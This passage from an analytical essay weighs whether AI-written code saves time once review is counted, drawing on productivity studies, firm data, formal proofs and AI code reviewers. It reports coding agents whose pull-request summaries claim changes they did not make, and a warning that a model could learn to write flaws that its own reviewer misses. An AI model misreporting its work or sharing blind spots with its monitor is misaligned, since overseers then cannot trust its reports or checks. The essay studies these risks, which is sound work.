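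Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower process, "codebase saturation". Each change an agent makes becomes part of what later agents read, and over months the tests and documentation come to reflect the agents' judgements. A reviewer who compares new code with the code around it may be comparing an agent's mistake with an earlier copy of the same mistake. Both patterns are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and say that measuring how strongly reviewers anchor on explanations would require data that only the labs have.

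Coding agents rarely write summaries that plainly contradict their code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, searched 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flagged 1.7% as clear mismatches, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand, and in 45% the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Projects accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others, so reviewers probably notice many of these cases.

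But the search relied on simple signs, such as whether a pull request that mentioned tests had changed any test files. It would not have flagged the summary of the managers' rule, because that summary describes the code loosely enough to be true. A summary that repeats the code's mistake is more likely to mislead a reviewer than one that doesn't fit the code at all.

Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI's comments can steer people who read code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which an AI-written review changed where expert developers looked when they reviewed code. They found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The study tested a reviewer's comments rather than an author's summary of its own code, but the same remedy probably works for both. Reviewers can read the specification and the code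 first, note what they think the code does, and only then open the agent's explanation. This takes a few minutes and would also work for a colleague's explanation.

### What this means for the detection rate

None of these studies reports p for both AI-written code and comparable human code, but the 400-line example can show how large the difference would have to be for the two routes to take the same time. The human route takes 18 hours, with reviewers finding half the remaining defects in each pass. The table gives the detection rate at which the AI route would also take 18 hours, assuming the rate is the same in every pass.

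| Defects in the AI's code before review | If a pass takes 2 hours | If a pass takes 3.2 hours (60% longer) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as in the human author's code | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

If reviewers read the AI's code at their normal speed, p has to fall from 0.5 to below 0.3 before writing by hand takes less time. No measurement so far has shown a drop that large. If they read 60% more slowly and gain nothing from it, a drop to 0.43 is enough when the AI leaves twice as many defects, which is plausible for complicated code. An organisation without its own data could reasonably start by assuming the same p for human and AI code, then check whether its decision would still hold if p were 0.3 for the AI's code.

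An experiment could measure whether AI-written code is harder to check than a colleague's. Experienced developers and current agents would write the same components from the same specifications, and researchers would select defects from each set of code that match in kind and severity. Professional reviewers would look for these defects without knowing who wrote the code, while the researchers recorded the share found, the time taken and the false alarms. A second group of reviewers would be told who wrote the code, and a third would also get the agent's summary. Comparing the results would separate the effects of the code itself, knowing who wrote it and reading the summary. The researchers would also have to report how often each kind of defect occurred in each set, because matching the defects would hide any tendency of agents to leave more of the kinds that people overlook.

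The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.3, it would need, for each kind of code, about 93 attempts to find a defect. Thirty-two reviewers, as many as Khojah and colleagues recruited, would supply 96 if each checked AI-written code containing three defects and human-written code containing three. Each further group would need about as many people again, and somewhat more if reviewers differ a lot in skill.

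## Whether the time saved in writing survives review

Researchers can measure the outcome of the break-even comparison without knowing the detection rate by recording how long tasks take, or how much software people finish, with and without AI. These results already include much of the time spent on review. Only one of the four main bodies of evidence comes from an experiment that assigned AI at random, and each uses a different measure, from hours per task to finished releases.

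### METR's two experiments

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial in which tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and models that are now several generations old.

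Few studies come closer to comparing work with and without AI at a fixed standard of quality. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so longer code or work split into more pieces couldn't make AI look better. Strict reviewers also held code written with and without AI to the same standard. The recorded time included the author's changes after review but not the reviewers' hours, so it covers only part of V.

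Checking the AI's output explains only part of the slowdown. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and about 11 of those minutes went on this checking. Without the checking, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes. Prompting the AI and waiting for its answers probably account for some of the remaining slowdown.

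The developers didn't notice that they had slowed down. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. An engineer's impression that AI saved time on a component is therefore weak evidence that it did.

In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second experiment with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

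METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

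These gaps are a serious problem for estimating how much AI speeds up programming in general. They matter less for deciding what to write by hand, since nobody would choose to hand-code the tasks where developers were surest that AI would help. On the tasks developers were willing to do with or without AI, it saved so little time on average that some may well have gone faster by hand.

Developers might be able to tell which tasks AI will speed up more. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, compared METR's results with the predictions developers had made before each coin flip. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developers were right about which group would benefit more but much too optimistic about the amount, since saving an hour on a two-hour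 task would be a 50% reduction.

Even this modest success is uncertain. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, partly because it gave a bigger difference, and didn't calculate confidence intervals. The threshold also favours long tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute task, so AI may just have helped more with longer work. An organisation that reserves components for its engineers to write by hand because they feel that would be quicker may not do much better than chance.

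### From lines of code to releases

METR could study only a few dozen people. Demirer and colleagues gave up random assignment to cover more than 100,000. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They chose an earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

After developers adopted interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches, they produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more releases (packaged versions of the software). After adopting autocomplete tools, developers produced 228% more lines and 10% more releases.

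The difference between 741% and 20% exaggerates how much of the benefit disappears. Lines of code can overstate the work done, since an AI can use 50 lines where a person would use 10. The number of releases can understate it, because a team that releases every month may put twice as much into each release. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, without any increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

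To explain the pattern, they model software production as a series of stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two.

An elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the price of code halves relative to the human effort needed to review and release it. With an elasticity of 1, the firm would use twice as much code for each hour of effort. With an elasticity of 0.25, it would use only 19% more, because extra code is a poor substitute for someone's attention. With an elasticity of zero, it would use no more code per hour, because it needs the two in fixed proportions.

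The same number determines how much of a gain reaches the next stage. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which that output rises when the stage receives 1% more from the stage before. The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount.

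This limit applies only while human effort at the next stage stays the same, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. If that effort doubled along with the code, output would double too. A low elasticity therefore means that a team must move people from writing to review before it can benefit much from AI.

The same is true of the 400-line example. A team can produce five components by hand in 90 hours, spending 60 on writing and 30 on review. If AI writes the code and its defects are as easy to see as those in human-written code, the team can produce nine components in the same time, spending 18 hours on specifying and 72 on review. But if the team still spends only 30 hours on review, it finishes fewer than four components, and the people who used to write the code have more than 50 hours with nothing to do.

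### How firms absorbed the extra pull requests

Companies seem to have moved people into review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) use data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineers' work, to compare firms that adopted AI agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that the time a firm takes to complete the security checks, legal approval and trials involved in buying such tools has little to do with how fast it is growing. If so, the comparison is close to fair.

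The paper's November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) gives its main estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
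| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% |

An issue is a task on a team's list, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and engineers mark it resolved once the code is in use. Resolved issues are therefore closer to finished work than pull requests.

These estimates allow a rough answer to whether the saved hours survive review. In an earlier version of the paper, from August, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers. If total hours also stayed the same and engineers only coded and reviewed, the hours cut from coding must equal the hours added to review, so review used to take about half as long as coding (22.7 divided by 43.4 is 0.52). The human route in the 400-line example has about the same ratio, with 12 hours of writing and 6 of review.

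On these assumptions, review took up all the hours that AI freed, but the firms resolved 13.7% more issues in the same total hours. Each issue therefore took 12% fewer hours, which would cut the 18 hours of the human route to about 16. Some of the time saved in writing remains after review, but most of it is lost by the time the work is finished.

Even the 13.7% is uncertain. Woodruff notes that Chen and Stratton call it borderline, and their August version found no significant increase and ruled out one above 12%. The estimate for pull requests also rose between the two versions, from 23% to 35.7%. The November version's data run five months longer, to August 2026, so the agents may have improved or firms may have learned to use them better. The set of firms changed as well.

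The extra output didn't clearly bring more defects, since the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. In the August version, a larger share of changes needed revision before approval, which suggests that the code was worse when submitted and reviewers sent more of it back. That fits a higher D in the break-even comparison, with enough extra review to keep E about the same.

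Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to AI by approving code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Woodruff still cautions that companies that pay to analyse their engineers' work are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. One engineer did tell Chen and Stratton in an interview about outages caused by AI-generated changes. The engineer's company then required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

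People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff concludes that a company can't simply hire more reviewers, because its review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system.

This suggests that writing a component prepares a person to review later changes to it, a benefit that the break-even comparison for a single component leaves out. If people learn code mainly by writing it, a company that stops writing its own code will gradually run short of qualified reviewers, and V will rise for every later change. If reviewing teaches people enough, this won't happen. The study can't show which is true, since many of these reviewers presumably learned the code before agents arrived.

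Chen and Stratton also used their model to project output over the next five years. Output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Forecasts like these depend heavily on the model, but the difference gives managers a strong reason to shorten reviews. Woodruff worries that some managers will do this by having people read less of the code, which looks the same on a dashboard as reading faster.

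*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in that answer. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed the team down any more, but verification, code review and security did.

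### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues followed one software company in more detail. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by using developers whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group.

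The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Some of that increase reflects trends that affected everyone, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest came as developers gained experience with it. Studies of new users may therefore miss most of a tool's benefit.

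The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones. The numbers of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total.

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Reviewers coped partly by commenting less often. The next table converts He and colleagues' percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

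| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. To comment on the same share as in early 2025, reviewers would have had to comment on about 121 pull requests instead of 65. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. How far AI reviews can replace human ones is a separate question, but the company doubled its output with less human checking per change.

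The break-even comparison allows less checking if the code still meets the same standard for remaining defects. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes held steady, which is some evidence that it did, but lighter review is most likely to miss defects that people don't notice for a long time. Much of the earlier review may also have been unnecessary, since half of all pull requests were approved without comment even before the target.

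Chen and Stratton found that reviews became longer and more detailed, while He and colleagues found that they became thinner. But at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Reviewers may therefore have looked harder at some changes while letting many others through, which would help reconcile the two results.

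Public projects seem to save review for riskier changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* examines projects that merge some pull requests without review. Among agents' pull requests, 69% of changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. Among people's pull requests, 8% to 14% went unreviewed, whatever the type of change.

A few prolific accounts can also distort the average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to be reviewed, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. Accounts that automatically submit large numbers of pull requests had much lower review rates, at times below 30%.

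Better models might reduce reviewers' work by producing code that needs fewer corrections. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tests part of this idea with developers who had access to Claude Fable 5, lost it during a suspension and then got it back. It estimates that using the stronger model raised a pull request's chance of being merged by 2.7 percentage points, but the interval runs from a 2.6-point decrease to an 8.0-point increase, so there is no clear improvement. A stronger model could still save time if its code needed fewer rounds of correction before merging.

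### From averages to single components

Recent studies suggest that AI saves time on average, even after review, which is a good reason to let it write most components unless there is a specific argument against it. But the saving varies widely. At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could have been due to chance. The developers in METR's first trial, who became slower with AI, were also working on large, old projects. However, the newer repositories at He and colleagues' company also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

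Using AI can save time on average even when it takes longer for many components. In the 400-line example, using AI saves 8 hours when its defects are as easy to see as a person's, but takes 4 hours longer than writing by hand when they are harder to see. Suppose a team has nine components of the first kind and one of the second. Having AI write all ten takes 112 hours, compared with 180 by hand, so the team sees a 38% saving and has no reason to suspect that one component took longer. AI would save time on average until two thirds of the components were of the second kind.

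By the same arithmetic, finding the exception saves a team few hours. Writing the tenth component by hand would reduce the total from 112 hours to 108. A stronger reason to look for such components is to reduce L, the loss from remaining defects, which these studies barely measure. In a count of bug reports or reversed changes, a flaw in an access policy counts the same as a misaligned button. If a company gets 1,000 bug reports a year, one more report, of a bug that exposes customers' files, raises the total by only 0.1%.

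People also tend to give AI the easier work, and the averages reflect this. If engineers already write the most delicate components themselves, a study that finds no harm from AI can't show what would happen if AI wrote them too.

Larger studies won't easily solve this. METR's interval for new developers was 24 percentage points wide, even with hundreds of tasks. If a tenth of those tasks had involved access policies, the interval for access policies alone would have been about three times as wide, too wide to distinguish a large saving from a large loss. An organisation deciding about a particular component therefore has to use what it knows about that component to estimate the hours for specifying and checking it, and the likely loss from its defects.

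## How far tests, proofs and AI reviewers can replace human reading

In the 400-line example, the AI's code starts with 8 defects and the organisation accepts an average of 0.5. A team that wants to skip human review therefore needs automatic checks that remove about 94% of the defects. Most of these checks also need input from a person, usually a statement of what the right answer is, which somebody has to read carefully even if nobody reads the code.

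### Tests and where their answers come from

An example test, such as the one that expects page 1 of ten orders to contain orders 6 to 10, covers only one case. A person has to read the expected answer, even when an agent wrote the test, but doesn't have to read the code that produces it.

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input by generating thousands of inputs and looking for one that breaks it. For the shop, the rule might be that the pages joined together contain every order exactly once. This would expose code that drops a half-full last page, which a test with exactly ten orders would miss. Code that puts four orders on each page would still pass, so someone has to read the rules and ask what they leave out.

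If a program passes tests on n inputs drawn independently at random, engineers can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. After ten thousand successful tests, that limit is 0.03%. But a defect that affects one order list in a million would have only a 1% chance of showing up in those tests, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

A trusted reference program can supply the full answer for any input. It might be the old version of a component that the team is replacing, or a slow version simple enough to read. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison to check an automatic translation. An AI wrote solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, and a tool translated them into Lean. The researchers ran both versions on the same inputs and kept a program only if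 the Rust version gave the known answers and the Lean version matched it. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 passed every stage, and nobody had to read the translations. But the comparison covers only the inputs they tried, and most new components have no trusted predecessor.

### A parser whose author rarely reads it

*Software 2.0*, by Stannard, describes a project that relies almost entirely on such checks. The project, ShellSyntaxTree, is a parser that works out the structure of commands in the scripting languages bash and PowerShell. Stannard's AI assistant, Netclaw, uses it to decide whether a command matches a pattern the user has already approved. If the parser misreads a command, Netclaw may run something the user never approved. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, yet Stannard rarely reads the parser's code and has left an AI agent working on it unattended for days.

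Stannard credits three properties of the project:

- The parser has a narrow job. It describes how a command is built but doesn't judge whether the command is safe, and it returns a warning when a command is too complex to analyse.
- It is cheap to check. Stannard took thousands of commands from real use, worked out what the parser should make of them, and can run the whole collection in under a minute.
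- Mistakes come to light quickly. Stannard also maintains Netclaw, tries each new version of the parser there, and adds the failures to the collection.

Stannard spends a lot of time on specifications and on collecting examples and counterexamples. Stannard also reads the guide for programmers who use the parser, and checks whether Netclaw prompts for unnecessary approvals. Stannard had neither the time nor a thorough enough knowledge of the two languages to write the parser by hand.

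The method catches unnecessary approval requests more easily than wrongly approved commands, because users see a prompt only in the first case. Stannard looks for both, but commands from ordinary use probably include few designed to fool the parser. Stannard doesn't recommend the method for most software and advises people to read most AI-written code. Applications for end users hold personal data and passwords and connect to other systems, all of which takes a lot of work to verify.

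### What a proof leaves people to read

A formal proof can cover every possible input. In Lean, the language Claude used for its zlib proof, a small program called the kernel checks every step. People can leave checking the proof to the kernel, but they have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been one of the major open problems in mathematics. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, although reading it once at 200 lines an hour would take one person 85,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

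*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code for Alpöge's proof without errors. It also reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof establishes exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them finished in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human judgement was essential for deciding whether Mathlib's statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and experts had already vetted that statement.

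The community used several checkers because even a kernel can have defects. In July, the release notes for Lean (2026) disclosed that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have that defect, but it had recently had a different one, and a single false proof could have exploited both. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

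A proof gives people confidence but not understanding. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft still rests on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could fully explain why. An engineer could be in the same position with a proved component. It would behave as proved, but nobody would have a theory of it in Naur's sense, and people would depend on an AI to change it.

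Checking the statement can also be a lot of work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example of how a statement can go wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The same statement about Lean's natural numbers is false, because they include zero and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because people can prove it and think they have proved more than they have.

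Some statements rest on far more definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and nobody has claimed to have checked some of them carefully. At 200 lines an hour, reading them once would take about 28 hours. In October, OpenAI also released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but people who heard only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed it did.

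### Specifications as long as the code

The meaning of the Riemann hypothesis has been settled for more than a century, and its definitions were already in a library that experts trust. Most software has neither advantage. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give the example of a function that sorts every third item in a list and leaves the others where they are. A programmer can write it in three lines of Python, but the formal specification takes 14 because it has to state that the output contains the same items as the input, that every third item is in order, and that the others haven't moved.

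Yang and colleagues wrote specifications for all 164 small functions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The work took several person-weeks from researchers with years of experience in theorem proving. If "several" means four, that is about an hour per function, whereas many programmers could write one of the functions in a few minutes.

AI can write specifications too, but it is hard to measure how well. Yang and colleagues tested each specification on concrete cases, which an AI had to prove the specification allowed. They also looked for wrong answers that the specification would accept. The best model, from late 2025, scored 28%. But the best model could prove all the correct cases for only 30% of the human-written specifications, so the low scores may reflect weak proving more than bad specifications. A person would still have to read an AI's specification, which might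 be longer than the code.

For other components, such as an access policy, nobody knows the specification yet. Writing the policy in a proof language forces people to decide, for example, whether someone who moves from payroll to marketing may still open last year's payroll files, but they have to make that decision themselves.

### Defects at the edges of a proof

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls what other programs may do with the hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 11 person-years, five times as much work, or about 20 including the tools and methods the team developed for it. The team also had to assume that the compiler, the hardware,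 the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. AI could now do much of the proving, but someone would still have to decide what to assume.

The assumptions behind a proof can fail. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the tools that run the proof checker.

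One system's shim layer treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. Another system was supposed to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the code still passed verification because the specification did not require the protection. The same system's build tool could report that any program had passed, even an obviously incorrect one, because it stopped reading the checker's output before reaching the message that the checker had crashed.

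The code where these bugs occurred was usually a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Reading a few hundred lines carefully takes a few hours, so a proof can save a lot of review if people know which lines it leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of tests for those parts, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They recommend breaking the code on purpose to see whether verification fails. If it still passes, something is missing from the specification. An AI agent could run this check cheaply on every proved component.

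Newer AI-written code has the same weak points. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of attacks on Claude's Lean rewrite of zlib. Another Claude agent, which had not been told that the program was proved correct, fuzzed it by running it about 106 million times on deliberately malformed files. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and every Lean proof relies on. A 156-byte file could also crash the part that unpacks archives, for which nobody had written theorems.

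### How well AI models prove code

AI models have quickly become better at writing code and proving that it meets a given formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the largest set of such tasks. When researchers released the set, models succeeded on only 27% of the tasks in Lean. In February 2026, *AlgoVeri* still called the search for proofs in Lean a significant barrier. By October, Ganguly and colleagues had a system that settled all 77 of *AlgoVeri*'s tasks. It used Claude Fable 5 without extra training and sometimes ran more than 300 agents on one proof.

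Ganguly and colleagues' system had solved nearly all the problems in existing tests, so they made a harder test from the Rust programs they had translated. These programs use numbers of limited size, so a proof also has to rule out overflow, where a result is too large to store. Given 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000, or 52.7%. It proved 84% of statements about edge cases but only 31% of explicit contracts, which set out what a program needs and what it guarantees. An AI wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

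The programs were solutions to puzzles, each a single function that keeps no data between calls. Many real components, such as schedulers, do keep data, which usually makes them harder to prove correct. Cryptography is a promising exception because its specifications already exist as mathematics. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using AI to prove the correctness of cryptographic code written for production use.

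In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) has agents write the specifications as well. On three existing code bases, the agents produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, with almost no human work. This is a good way to find bugs, but a large number of theorems is weak evidence that no bugs remain, because an agent can mistake a bug for intended behavior and prove that the code always behaves that way.

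### What AI reviewers catch

Review by another AI provides a weaker guarantee than a proof, but it does not require a formal specification. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI runs on every internal pull request. Earlier tools usually had access to only the changed lines, while this one can search the whole code base and run code. In tests, this extra access helped a GPT-5 model find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

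OpenAI deliberately lets the reviewer miss some defects to avoid false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Its rule for whether a comment is worth making amounts to

q × L − c − (1 − q) × f > 0

where q is the chance that the comment is right, L the loss that fixing the defect would avoid, c the time it takes to check the comment, and f the further cost of a false alarm. Suppose c and f are each 15 minutes. If the defect would cost an hour, the comment is worth making only if q is above 40%. If it would cost 40 hours, the comment is worth making even if only one in 80 such comments is right. A team should therefore ask for many more comments on an access policy than on a settings page, and OpenAI's reviewer lets teams adjust this.

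Checking a comment can take much longer than 15 minutes. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls several occasions when a comment seemed wrong but turned out, after an hour's work, to be right.

The AI reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's cloud coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The rest aren't necessarily false alarms, since authors may ignore a correct comment or leave it for later. The figures also don't measure how many defects the reviewer missed.

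*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of defects that AI reviewers find. The researchers traced 174 known defects in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that had introduced them, then had AI tools review those pull requests. The best systems, which used models from the GPT-5 family, found about a third of the defects, including nearly half of the most severe ones and about a quarter of the moderate ones. Every model they tried did better when asked to criticise and revise its own review.

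Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. The other 22% is the closest these results come to a false-alarm rate. By comparison, Dong's AI reviewer raised false alarms on 16% of correct programs over eight readings.

Comparing that third with the 60% of faults that Basili and Selby's professionals found by reading is unfair to the AI, because the projects had already merged these pull requests, so any people who reviewed them had missed the defects. However, the test was made easier by an AI that first removed defects it judged impossible to detect from the code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead tests whether AI tools find the problems that human reviewers raised. Tools including Claude Code and Codex found about 40% of them. It makes sense to use both human and AI reviewers, since each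 finds problems that the other misses, but neither result comes near the 94% that would make human reading unnecessary. Newer models probably do better, though how much better is unclear.

### Shared blind spots

If an AI writes the code, the tests and the review, a single misunderstanding can get past all three. The best-known evidence that independent work can go wrong in the same places comes from an experiment with human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every version on a million inputs.

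Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. The students had worked separately, but some inputs were hard for many of them.

The same data also show why comparing programs is still worthwhile. Knight and Leveson's failure counts imply that when one version failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input only about 2% of the time, so comparing the two would have exposed about 98% of the failures. Two programs by the same AI model may have much more in common than programs by two students, so a team that checks one against the other should expect to catch less.

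OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes the code. Trębacz warns that the model could learn to write flawed code that its own reviews don't catch. The reviewer already finds a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in Codex's. This may be because the reviewer and Codex share blind spots, or because Codex fixes the mistakes it can recognise before submitting the code. Either way, the reviewer is less useful on code that Codex wrote.

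Checks of different kinds are less likely to miss the same faults. In the experiment by Littlewood and colleagues, one reading and one round of testing left fewer faults than two readings. Fuzzing found a defect in Lean's runtime that no proof about zlib could have revealed, and nanoda rejected false proofs that Lean's own kernel would have accepted.

The 400-line example can show how much such a combination helps. Suppose an AI reviewer finds a third of the defects and extra tests find half, about the share that professionals found in Basili and Selby's study when they tested programs against their specifications. People then review the code until 0.5 defects remain. As before, each pass finds half the remaining defects in human-written code and a quarter in AI-written code.

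| Automatic checks before human review | Human author (hours) | AI author, defects harder to see (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 22 |
| AI reviewer | 18 | 20 |
| Extra tests | 16 | 18 |
| AI reviewer and extra tests | 16 | 14 |
| The same, but the AI reviewer finds only a tenth of the AI author's defects | 16 | 16 |

Either check alone leaves the human route faster, but together they reverse the result. They save more time on the AI's code because each pass that people can skip would have found so little. In the bottom row, the AI reviewer shares most of the author's blind spots, and the two routes tie. (The table assumes that the checks miss defects independently, and leaves out the hours people spend on tests and on checking the reviewer's comments.)

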